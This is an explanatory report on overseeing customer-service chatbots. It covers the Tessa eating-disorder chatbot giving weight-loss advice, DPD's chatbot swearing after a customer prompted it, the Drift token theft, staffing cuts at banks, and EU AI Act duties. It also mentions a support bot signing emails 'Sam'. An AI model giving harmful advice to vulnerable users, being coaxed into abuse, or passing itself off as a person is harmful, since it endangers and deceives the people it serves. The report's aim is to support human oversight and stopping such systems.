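In the same statement, NEDA said that someone had hacked the chatbot. Thorbecke's *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* reported that Thompson also blamed "bad actors" trying to trick it. Some visitors were certainly testing Tessa after the news about the helpline, but asking an eating-disorder charity about weight is hardly an attack. Cass's upgrade explains how Tessa could produce an answer that nobody had written. Even Rauws seems to have missed the connection at first. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quoted him as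 still trying to determine how "a closed system" had allowed such content. The Wall Street Journal reported his account of the 2022 upgrade only the following week.

Cass counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, or 0.1%. At that rate, a reviewer reading 50 random messages would have had a 5% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But at least two other specialists who tried Tessa got similar advice, so the rate was probably far higher when people asked about weight. A tester who asked ten questions about dieting might well have found the fault.

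NEDA had no chatbot or staff ready to replace Tessa. It was already closing the helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Thompson denied that Tessa was meant to replace the helpline, although in March she had written to volunteers about a "pivot" to AI and named Tessa. Visitors still had a screening tool and a map of other resources. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had rechecked all its content.

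### DPD: swearing after a system update

On 18 January 2024, DPD customer Ashley Beauchamp posted screenshots on X of a chat with the company's chatbot. It had not helped him find a missing parcel. He asked it to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear, and it did both (University of Sydney, 2026).

DPD said that "an error occurred after a system update yesterday" and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat (Fortune, 2024). The reports don't date this statement, but if the explanation is correct, the update must have gone live on the day of Beauchamp's post or shortly before. The AI part was off by the morning of 20 January, when *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reported it. DPD therefore disabled it less than two and a half days after the post, and perhaps within hours.

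Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* shows that DPD could remove the AI part without closing the whole chat. Customers kept the rest of the chatbot and DPD's human customer service. The record doesn't show who ordered this, who carried it out or whether an outside supplier ran the AI.

DPD did not explain what the update had changed. The update could have replaced the model, dropped an instruction or switched off a filter. The chatbot might have sworn even before the update if someone had asked it to. DPD could have checked this by giving Beauchamp's requests to the previous version, but it did not publish any such test.

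The University of Sydney blames the launch of customer-facing AI without adequate oversight. DPD said it had run AI in its chat successfully for several years, so the criticism probably fits the update better than the launch. A tester who asked the updated chatbot to swear would have found the problem before Beauchamp did. But if the head of customer service didn't know about the update, they had no reason to ask anyone to test it.

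The swearing embarrassed DPD more than it harmed Beauchamp. According to TechInformed, he still did not have his parcel when his post had passed 25,000 likes. Disabling the AI did not solve that problem. An engineer searching the logs for swear words would find the offensive reply but could miss the chatbot's earlier failure to help. Someone from customer service reading the same chat would be more likely to notice both.

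### Drift: stolen access behind normal conversations

Drift is a chat product that Salesloft's customers put on their own websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held an access token for each connected company, and anyone who has such a token can open the company's records without a password.

In 2025 an intruder stole these tokens from Salesloft and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the supplier's account of what followed. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of Google's security analysts. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift, describes its own response.

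| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's code storage |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from Salesforce customers |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel the tokens linking Drift to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift and removes all Salesloft software |
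| 28 August | Google finds that the theft also affected Drift's email connection, and cuts that connection |
| 2 September | Salesloft announces that Drift will go offline |
| 5 September | Drift goes offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

A customer-service manager could have read every Drift conversation that August without finding anything wrong. Salesloft said it detected the problem on 20 August but didn't explain how, and Larsen and colleagues don't identify who first noticed it.

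Each company could stop only part of the system. Salesloft could cancel many of the tokens and take Drift offline, and Cloudflare could remove Drift from its own systems. Salesforce later disconnected all of Salesloft's products as a precaution, on 28 August according to Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025). The published notices name the organisations that acted but not the individuals who gave the orders.

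Salesloft's first notice could also have led customers to restore Drift's connection to Salesforce too soon. Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect the two but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that someone had already stolen tokens, so an administrator who followed the instructions would not have known why Salesloft had cut the connection. Salesloft also said that companies that hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but eight days later Google's analysts advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in the product as potentially compromised.

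When Drift went offline, its chat window disappeared from customers' websites, and Salesloft mentioned no substitute in its notice. The core chat returned after 11 days, and some connections to other software returned later. In March 2026 the company, now called Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer customers to another supplier, 1mind.

### Notice of a change, and the right to refuse it

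Advance notice would have helped NEDA most, but only if it was in plain language. A charity manager could easily approve an "enhanced question and answer feature" without realising what it meant. Cass would have needed to write something like "Tessa will now give answers that no one has written or checked." Thompson could then have consulted the researchers, who had kept generated answers out of Tessa because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users.

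Even the word "AI" would not have been clear enough, because software can use AI just to choose among pre-written replies. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that the researchers' version of Tessa already included a "proprietary AI algorithm", although the researchers described it as rule-based. A business owner therefore needs to ask whether the software also writes replies itself.

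NEDA might have had little power to refuse the addition of AI, like a shop whose supplier is retiring a model. Cass added AI to its chatbots generally, and NEDA paid nothing, so NEDA's only real choice may have been to leave before the change took effect.

Suppliers can forget to send notices or misjudge which changes matter, so a company also needs a way to detect changes itself. This would have been easy with the original Tessa, because every reply should have matched a text on the researchers' list. A simple program could have checked replies against the list and alerted NEDA to the first one that wasn't on it. Cass would have had to share the replies, or NEDA could have had the program ask Tessa a few questions each day. A chatbot that is already generative has no such list, so the company has to run test questions with known answers instead.

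DPD's head of customer service would have needed only a short message saying that an update was going live that afternoon. To find the fault, someone would also have had to test the chatbot with the kinds of requests annoyed customers make, such as asking it to insult the company. Routine questions about deliveries might not have revealed it.

Requiring approval for changes would have made no difference in the Drift case, because the intruder acted in secret. Customers needed prompt notice of the security problem. Cloudflare received notice three days after Salesloft cancelled the tokens and six days after the intruder copied the main batch of Cloudflare's data.

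Notices can also go to the wrong person. In 2026 Clari/Salesloft announced on its security site that two other chatbot companies, Ada and 1mind, would start handling data for its services, including Drift. Security or privacy staff are the most likely to subscribe to such a site. They would check how the new company protects data, but might not think to ask whether customers will get different answers. The IT owner should forward any notice that could affect the replies and ask the business owner for a decision. Forwarding every notice would be easier, but the business owner would soon start ignoring them.

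### What returning to an earlier version can repair

Rollback, or returning to a saved earlier version, would have suited Tessa well because the researchers had tested the original in a trial. If Cass had kept a copy, it could have removed the generated answers and left the scripted programme running. NEDA would still have had to check the scripts, because rollback might have restored the advice about healthy snacks if Rauws was right that it was pre-written.

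DPD could probably have returned to the version it was using before the update. This would have kept the AI available to customers while engineers looked for the error. It would also have tested DPD's explanation that the update was the cause, because the old version should then not have sworn. Switching off the AI was still a reasonable first step, since it stopped the problem whether or not the old version had the same fault.

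Restoring an earlier version of Drift would not have helped, because the intruder had copies of the tokens and Salesloft had to replace them. Restoring an old backup along with its credentials could have undone some of that work. A company therefore needs separate instructions for a bad answer and for stolen access, or an engineer under pressure may follow the wrong ones.

Rollback also can't undo what has already happened. Maxwell had already read the diet advice, Beauchamp's screenshots were public, and the intruder still had the data. Cloudflare searched the records stolen from it, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, and it notified the affected customers on 2 September.

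### Why IT or security should be able to stop a chatbot first

Who can best recognise a fault depends on what has gone wrong. An engineer would probably not have recognised Tessa's diet advice as dangerous, because it would have been ordinary advice for many other people, so NEDA's specialists had to make that judgement. Almost anyone at DPD could see that the chatbot shouldn't swear at customers. With Drift, only technical staff could interpret the evidence, and asking a marketing or customer-service manager to approve a shutdown would have delayed it without adding any relevant knowledge.

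An IT or security owner should therefore be able to disconnect a chatbot at once if there are signs that someone has stolen its credentials. Dynatrace, a Salesloft customer, disabled Drift when it learned of the incident. Elastic, another customer, had received no notice that the theft affected it, but started its emergency procedure anyway because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce records were safe but that the theft had exposed one email account. If it had waited for a notice, it would have discovered the exposed account later, or perhaps not at all.

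The right to act quickly would have helped Cloudflare only if someone had also noticed the intruder quickly. The intruder first entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and copied the main batch of data on 17 August in just over three minutes, too fast for anyone to approve a shutdown. Cloudflare had more than four days to act before then, but it didn't know about the intrusion until 23 August. It later recommended monitoring for unusually large data exports. An automatic limit on exports would be better still, since it doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert.

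Giving a chatbot less access protects a company even when nobody notices the theft. Sophos (2025) said it significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data by using Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. The drawback for the business owner is that staff may have to copy enquiries into the customer records by hand. The two owners should agree on this trade-off before launch, when the business owner can still say which records the chatbot needs.

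Removing the chat window is not enough to stop this kind of theft, because the tokens can remain valid. CyberScoop reports that the breach also affected former Drift customers. Salesloft couldn't cancel every connection itself, because some customers managed their own keys to other software and had to cancel them there. Salesloft told them they could find a list of their connections in Drift's settings, but they could no longer open Drift after 5 September. An IT owner therefore needs a separate list of every system the chatbot can reach, with instructions for disconnecting each one.

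Stopping as a precaution can also disrupt a service that turns out to be safe. When Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products on 28 August, Salesloft's users could no longer exchange records with Salesforce. The interruption had lasted about ten days when Dynatrace heard, on 7 September, that the connections were working again. Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had done more than look around the main Salesloft product. Salesforce couldn't have known that when it disconnected the products, so its decision still looks sensible, but much of the disruption fell on sales staff at other companies.

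Putting a time limit on the right could reduce this downside. The security team could disconnect the chatbot from customer records immediately and tell the business owner within an hour. The two owners would have a day to decide whether to close the chat window as well. In many cases the chatbot could keep answering general questions without access to any records. Closing everything is safer if the supplier might still have an intruder in its systems, as Salesloft might have in late August.

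The business owner should wait for technical staff to confirm the repair before reconnecting the chatbot, as with any restart. The head of sales may want it back the same afternoon, and Salesloft's first notice would have seemed to support that. The security team should agree only once it knows how the intruder got in, or has at least replaced every credential the chatbot used.

The business owner still has a lot to do during a technical emergency. Cloudflare brought security, IT, legal, communications and business leaders into one response team, which had to work out what customers might have pasted into their support requests and what to tell them. Somebody also had to decide how visitors would reach the company without a chatbot. *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Salesloft's first announcement that Drift would go offline "in the very near future".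 It went offline less than three days later, at 6 a.m. US Eastern time on a Friday. A company that relied on Drift for urgent enquiries had until then to find people to answer them.

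## Commonwealth Bank and Klarna: keeping staff who can take over

Drift's users had some notice before it went offline, but a company whose own chatbot starts giving wrong answers may need staff to take over within minutes. Customers will keep asking questions after the company switches the chatbot off, and if it has cut its customer-service staff too far, hardly anyone will be there to answer them. A manager authorized to stop the chatbot may then leave it running, because a queue of several hundred people is much more visible than a few dozen customers who got wrong answers.

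Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Swedish payments company Klarna automated much of their customer service and later found they needed some of the people they had planned to do without.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and 2,000 calls a week

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. The bank said automating simple queries let its staff focus on those "that need empathy and experience". In July it planned to cut 90 jobs, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* attributed 45 of them to the voice bot. The bank had claimed the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

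Staff on the phones told their union, the Finance Sector Union, that this was "an outright lie". The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union says it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

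Even if the bot did reduce calls by 2,000 a week, that was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. CX Foundation (2026) reports that the bank's contact centres have more than 2,400 agents, who handle 50,000 conversations a day. That is about 350,000 a week, or 146 per agent, so 2,000 fewer calls would save the work of about 14 people. This estimate is rough, because the bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on. But 2,000 calls are only 0.6% of the weekly total, and an outage or a change in interest rates could easily add more than that.

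On 21 August 2025 the bank reversed its decision. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, it conceded that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites a newspaper report that the bank conceded workloads had risen.

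The bank backed down four days before the next hearing, so the admission came from the bank and was not a finding by the commission. The commission later found that the bank had not been fully transparent about redundancies, but that ruling concerned 283 other jobs (Robbie, 2025, *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’*).

The statements from the bank and the union don't establish that the voice bot caused the extra calls, though some accounts blame it. Brunskill, in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*, summarises an earlier news report as saying that the bot had increased calls. But the bot could have saved 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that for some other reason. To find out, the bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to staff and compared the staff time used per caller in each group, including repeat calls.

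Whatever its cause, the overtime was a warning that the bank probably had little spare capacity to cover a failure of the voice bot. Contact centres use overtime and team leaders to handle calls when something breaks, and the bank was already using both for ordinary calls while it planned to cut 45 jobs.

### Fewer people on chat in 2026

The bank later made bigger changes to its chat service. Microsoft, which supplies the AI platform, reported that about 84.6% of the bank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 ended "in the messaging channel". Brunskill reports that hundreds of overseas workers who supported the chat service have lost their jobs, many of them contractors with the outsourcer Nutun near Johannesburg. One person familiar with the operation estimated that the changes would save the bank tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank replied that it had added more than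 140 roles at its Australian call centres over six months.

Those new employees could replace some of the lost capacity if they can also answer chats. According to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026), contractors generally fall outside the consultation duties in Australian employment law. In 2025 the union challenged the bank's call figures on behalf of the people who took the calls. When contractor roles are cut, there may be no one outside management who can challenge the figures, so the business owner has to check the forecast more carefully.

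The bank's chief executive, Comyn (2026), wrote in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work. He also warned that companies which cut jobs first to force faster change can weaken their own capability. This warning fairly describes the risk his bank took in 2025, although he doesn't mention the episode.

Bankwest, which belongs to Commonwealth Bank, needs less of a fallback for its AI, which summarises each chat and suggests responses while an employee conducts the conversation (Bankwest, 2026). If Bankwest had to switch those features off, its staff would work more slowly, but customers would still be talking to people who know the job.

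### Klarna: from 700 agents' work to new hiring, and back to AI

In February 2024, Klarna published results from its AI assistant's first month. It claimed the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers now finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. These are all Klarna's own figures. OpenAI repeated several of them on its website, but it supplied the AI, so that is not independent confirmation.

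Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised better service at lower prices for customers, more interesting work for employees and higher returns for investors. Verkkouutiset's *Yritys teetti 700 ihmisen työt tekoälyllä, näin siinä kävi*, a Finnish news article, reports that Klarna expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million. The company also stopped recruiting, according to TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*. Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose a live agent.

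The drop from 11 minutes to 2 may overstate the improvement, because an assistant that takes two thirds of chats probably takes the easier ones. If staff had spent 5 minutes on each chat in the easier two thirds and 23 minutes on each of the rest, their average would have been 11 minutes, but the improvement on the chats the assistant handled would be from 5 minutes to 2.

By August 2025, Klarna had rehired some of its customer-service staff after replacing them with chatbots, according to Information Age, which gives neither the number rehired nor the company's reasons. The 2024 figures don't explain the change, since the assistant matched staff on satisfaction and did better on repeat enquiries. But an assistant with a good average can still do badly on some subjects, and some customers want a person even when the software's answer is correct.

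Klarna still relied on automation. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). He added that the company didn't believe hiring was "the right approach at this point in time". He seems to have meant the company as a whole, which would leave room for a few more people in customer service.

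A year later, Klarna was still extending its use of AI. Its November 2026 press release *From returns to restaurant bookings* announces a separate personal assistant that handles shopping, returns and bookings, at first for a small group of users. The financial highlights in Klarna (2026) show 122 million active customers and third-quarter revenue of about $1 billion, but no figure for customer-service staff. An investor could not tell from them how many people would be available to take over if the customer-service assistant stopped.

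### The queue when the chatbot stops

A company can estimate that queue from three numbers: chats per hour, minutes of staff time per chat and staff on duty.

For planning, a company needs the time an agent spends working on each chat, which can be much shorter than the time the customer spends. At 11 minutes each, Klarna's 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours. But 700 people working 160 hours a month work only 112,000 hours in total, or just under 3 minutes per chat. Both the 11 minutes and the 3 minutes can be right if agents dealt with several customers at once, or if the 11 minutes included pauses while the customer looked for an order number.

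Suppose a shop receives 200 chats an hour and its chatbot closes 80% of them, leaving 40 for staff. Each takes one person 10 minutes, so the 10 people on duty can answer 60 an hour. They are busy two thirds of the time, and customers rarely wait long.

If the shop switches the chatbot off, all 200 chats an hour go to the same 10 people. The number of customers waiting after a given time is

hours × (chats per hour − staff × 60 ÷ minutes per chat).

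After two hours the queue is 2 × (200 − 60), or 280 customers, and the last of them will wait 4 hours and 40 minutes. Restarting the chatbot doesn't clear the queue unless those customers go back to the chatbot. Staff would again receive 40 new chats an hour and have time for only 20 more, so the backlog would take another 14 hours to clear.

Sending only some subjects to staff makes queues much shorter. The table assumes that 5% of chats are about returns and 30% are about deliveries, and that the chatbot normally closes 80% of chats on every subject.

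| What goes to staff | Chats reaching staff per hour | Waiting after two hours | Wait for the last customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the chatbot normally passes on | 40 | Hardly anyone | Short |
| All returns questions as well | 48 | Hardly anyone | Short |
| All delivery questions as well | 88 | 56 | 56 minutes |
| Everything | 200 | 280 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

This shop can block returns questions for as long as it likes and delivery questions for an hour or two. It can't sensibly send everything to staff, so if the fault affects every subject, it has to choose between leaving the chatbot on and telling most customers to come back later.

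The calculation is pessimistic in some ways. Many customers would give up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without an answer. The chats the chatbot normally closes are also probably simpler than the ones staff handle. If staff could answer those in 5 minutes, the shop would need 20 people instead of 34, but that is still twice as many as it has on duty.

### Why staffing is part of the means to stop

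In this example, the on-call engineer has the password and the authority to switch the chatbot off, but only the business owner can put more people on the rota to take over its work. The business owner therefore controls part of the company's ability to stop the chatbot, and can lose that ability by leaving too few staff on the rota, even if the software doesn't change.

Suppose the chatbot performs well for six months and the business owner cuts the team from 10 people to 7. The remaining staff can answer 42 chats an hour, just enough for the usual 40. If a fault in the returns information means that staff have to take returns questions, 48 chats an hour will arrive and the queue will grow by 6 an hour, or 360 customers over a 60-hour weekend. The procedure for blocking returns questions still works, but the company no longer has enough staff to use even this, the mildest restriction in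 the table.

A company should therefore treat a cut in customer-service staff as a change to the chatbot. Before agreeing to the cut, the business owner should update the table with the new staff numbers and tell the IT owner which restrictions are still usable. An engineer who doesn't know about the cut may follow the old instructions and create a queue that the remaining staff can't clear.

Keeping 24 extra people idle in case of a full shutdown would probably cost more than the chatbot saves, but with just five more trained people the shop could answer 90 chats an hour, just enough to keep up with the delivery questions. These five could be team leaders or employees who used to answer chats and now do other work. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* quotes the bank as saying that more than 500 people whose roles it cut in 2026 had moved to other roles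 there. Any of them who came from customer service could return for a few days if somebody keeps a list and renews their system access and training.

An outsourcing company can also supply extra people, but only if the contract requires it to keep them trained and says how quickly they must start. A business that cuts such a contract because its chatbot is doing well may lose the people who know its rules to other clients.

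Letting customers leave and read the reply later would also make the queue easier to bear. Computer Weekly's *Macquarie Bank rolls out AI agent to personalise customer support* describes a chatbot that hands customers over to staff in this way. The shop's 280 customers would not have to watch a screen for hours, but 10 people would still need nearly five hours to answer them. This approach also works much better for a question about a return than for a report of a stolen card.

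### What a periodic review should measure

Reports on chatbots usually start with cost and the share of chats closed without staff, because both are easy to count. But customers may still have the same problem after a chat is closed. Suppose a chatbot closes 800 of 1,000 chats and a quarter of those customers come back within a week with the same problem, which leaves 600 solved. After a redesign it closes 850, but 32% come back, which leaves 578 solved. The share of chats closed without staff has risen by five percentage points, although 22 fewer customers have had their problems solved.

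The headline figure can also be repeated as if it covered more than it does. Microsoft's 84.6% covers only self-service messaging, but Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* says that almost nine in ten "customer conversations" are resolved without help from an employee, and People Matters uses a similar phrase. A director who read either article might conclude that the bank could manage with a tenth of its staff, although its contact centre also handles 50,000 phone calls a day. A review should therefore state which conversations each percentage includes, as the dispute over the MyCity chatbot's accuracy also showed.

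For a customer-service chatbot, the business owner could add these measures:

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of correct answers in a random sample, checked by staff who know the rules | Wrong answers that customers believed |
| Share of customers who return within a week by chat, phone or email | Chats that closed without solving the problem |
| Calls, emails and overtime compared with the forecast | Work that has moved to another team |
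| Time taken to reach a person, and the share who give up | Too few staff, or a handover that is hard to find |
| Results for each subject and for vulnerable customers | Serious failures hidden by a good average |
| Staff needed and available if each subject, or the whole chatbot, stopped | A restriction that the company can no longer use |

Counting repeat contacts is useful only if the company counts them across all channels. A customer who gives up on the chatbot and phones instead looks like a success in the chat figures and like new demand in the call figures. Linking the two by customer number would show that the customer had switched from chat to phone. The third row would have been especially useful to Commonwealth Bank, since rising overtime was evidence against cutting jobs whether or not the voice bot was reducing calls.

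Rachel Round, who leads the bank's self-service teams, told Microsoft that the bank expects a person to step in when a customer's language suggests vulnerability. A count of these handovers includes only the vulnerable customers whom the software recognised. To find those it missed, a reviewer has to read some of the chats that the software closed without handing over to a person.

The last row needs an occasional test as well as a calculation. On a quiet morning, the shop could send all delivery questions to staff for half an hour. By the figures above, 44 chats would arrive, staff would answer 30, and the last of the other 14 customers would wait about a quarter of an hour. The business owner would learn how long these chats actually take and whether staff still remember the delivery rules after months in which the chatbot answered most of the questions. If staff have forgotten the rules,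 the shop should retrain them before it relies on them to take over or cuts any more of their jobs.

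## What the EU AI Act requires of a company that deploys a chatbot

For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mainly requires a notice that the customer is dealing with AI and some training for staff. The Act is stricter about systems it classifies as high-risk, which ordinary chatbots are not. A company that uses a high-risk system must put trained people in charge of it, and they must be able to stop it. It therefore has less freedom than Commonwealth Bank and Klarna had to decide how many people to keep behind their automated services.

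### Provider, deployer or both

A company's duties depend on its role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark.

A shop that subscribes to a supplier's finished chatbot and only configures it is a deployer, and the supplier is the provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the shop could become a provider as well if it built a chatbot in-house or modified a supplier's system, for instance with new training data, and ran the result under its own name. A shop that pays a developer to build its chatbot is also a provider, because the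 definition includes having a system developed. A shop whose engineers connect a rented language model to their own chat window and documents is most likely a provider too.

Many shops fall somewhere in between. They buy a finished chatbot, give it a new name and logo, write a system prompt and upload the returns policy. Such a shop is probably still only a deployer, because renaming a chatbot does not count as developing it and a prompt is not training data. That becomes harder to argue as the shop's engineers add their own tools and filters. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

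The Act counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment (the formal check that a high-risk system must pass) and it affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. An ordinary chatbot does not go through that check, so the term hardly matters until the chatbot takes on a high-risk task.

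### Why delivery questions are not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas such as employment and essential services. Answering delivery questions is not on that list. The table shows how the list applies to functions that a shop, insurer or employer might add to a chatbot.

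| What the chatbot does | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains delivery times, returns or instalment terms | Not high-risk | Not in Annex III |
| Refuses a refund | Not high-risk | Not in Annex III, whatever the amount |
| Checks an order for signs of financial fraud | Not high-risk | The entry on credit excludes fraud detection |
| Decides from a customer's income and debts whether to offer instalments | High-risk | Assesses creditworthiness |
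| Prices a person's life or health insurance | High-risk | Listed under essential services |
| Screens job applicants | High-risk | Listed under employment |
| Infers a caller's mood from their voice | High-risk | Emotion recognition from biometric data |

The last row applies only if the chatbot analyzes the customer's voice. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, so software that detects anger in typed words falls outside the definition.

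Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how much money is at stake. A chatbot that assesses a customer's credit for a €50 instalment plan is high-risk, but one that wrongly refuses a €2,000 refund is not. Most of the failures in the earlier sections would also fall outside the high-risk rules, including Air Canada's refund answer, DPD's swearing and New York's advice on tips. Tessa's case is less clear because a chatbot meant to prevent or treat an eating disorder might count as a medical device. An AI medical device that needs an outside safety assessment is high-risk under the product rules.

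Having an employee approve each credit decision would not change the classification. Addleshaw Goddard explain that, under the Commission's draft guidelines (published on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry), human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) read the draft as meaning that a supplier who markets a general-purpose system for Annex III uses may be unable to avoid the classification just by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

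The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A chatbot that collects a customer's income figures and passes them to a lender without assessing them might qualify, though the provider would first have to document why it qualifies. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and judging someone's credit from their personal data almost always involves profiling.

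A small edit to the system prompt can turn a shop's chatbot into a high-risk system. Suppose an employee adds a line telling the chatbot to ask about income and rent, and to refuse instalments to anyone who seems unable to afford them, a purpose the supplier never intended. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's documentation, testing and design duties. Whoever approves prompts therefore needs to check them against the Annex III list of high-risk uses.

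### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the provider to design an interactive AI system so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The European Commission lists customer-support chatbots among the systems covered. The rule has an exception for systems that are obviously AI, but the Commission doesn't extend it to helpdesk chatbots, because customers may mistake the replies for a person's.

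The duty falls on the provider, even though the deployer often controls the web page. A shop that subscribes to a supplier's chatbot therefore has no duty of its own under Article 50(1), but its web designer could cover up the supplier's notice. The contract should specify who checks that the notice still appears after a redesign. A shop that isn't sure whether it is a provider can display a notice anyway, which costs almost nothing. Faegre Drinker (2026) put the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

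The Commission considers it insufficient to mention AI only in the terms and conditions, to call the chatbot an "assistant", or to state on a large website that its services use AI. Cursor's support chatbot, which signed its emails "Sam", would have needed a much plainer disclosure. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, for example when a customer asks about a delivery. The Commission expects repeated reminders to be necessary in riskier settings, including complaints handling, so a customer disputing a refund may need several. The chatbot must also identify itself as AI when someone asks.

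Article 50(1) doesn't cover Bankwest's chats because an employee conducts them with the help of AI suggestions. The exemption depends on a person properly reviewing and sending the replies, so a company can't claim it just because staff could have stepped in.

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate text may also have to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This is work for the supplier or the IT owner, since the customer never sees the mark.

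The Article 50 notice does not make a wrong answer lawful. The Commission points out that complying with Article 50 does not indicate that the use of a system is otherwise lawful. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that its users knew not to trust AI blindly.

### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 applies to every chatbot, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people operating and using their systems. Since July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

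The measures must still fit the person's knowledge and the setting, and they also cover people outside the company who operate the chatbot for it, such as outsourced reviewers. A company could teach customer-service staff in an hour that a chatbot can state a false rule confidently, and have them practise finding one in a transcript. That would probably go further than the law requires. A company could also comply with a generic online course that doesn't make its reviewers any better at spotting errors.

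The Act imposes almost no other AI-specific duties on the shop if its chatbot is an ordinary one. It does not require the shop to read conversations, keep logs or decide who may switch the chatbot off. The shop makes those choices itself, and its main legal reason to make them well is the risk of a claim like Moffatt's.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

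| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
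| Carry out human oversight (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same two dates |

The relevant date for a chatbot that assesses credit is 2 December 2027. The August 2028 date would apply only to something like a chatbot that counts as a medical device.

Systems lawfully on the market before the deadline do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore avoid the requirements by launching its credit chatbot in November 2027, but the exemption may not last. Suppliers replace models often, and a new model at the centre of a credit assessment looks like a significant change.

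### What the high-risk rules add

Article 14, on design, requires the provider to build or specify a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice abnormal behavior, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation because a computer made it.

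If a credit chatbot is stopped after a customer has entered her income but before she has received an answer, halting safely would mean passing her to an employee instead of recording a refusal. The people who oversee the system must also be able to stop it. If only the supplier's help desk can pause the chatbot, and the desk is closed for the weekend, the shop's overseers can't exercise the oversight described in Article 14.

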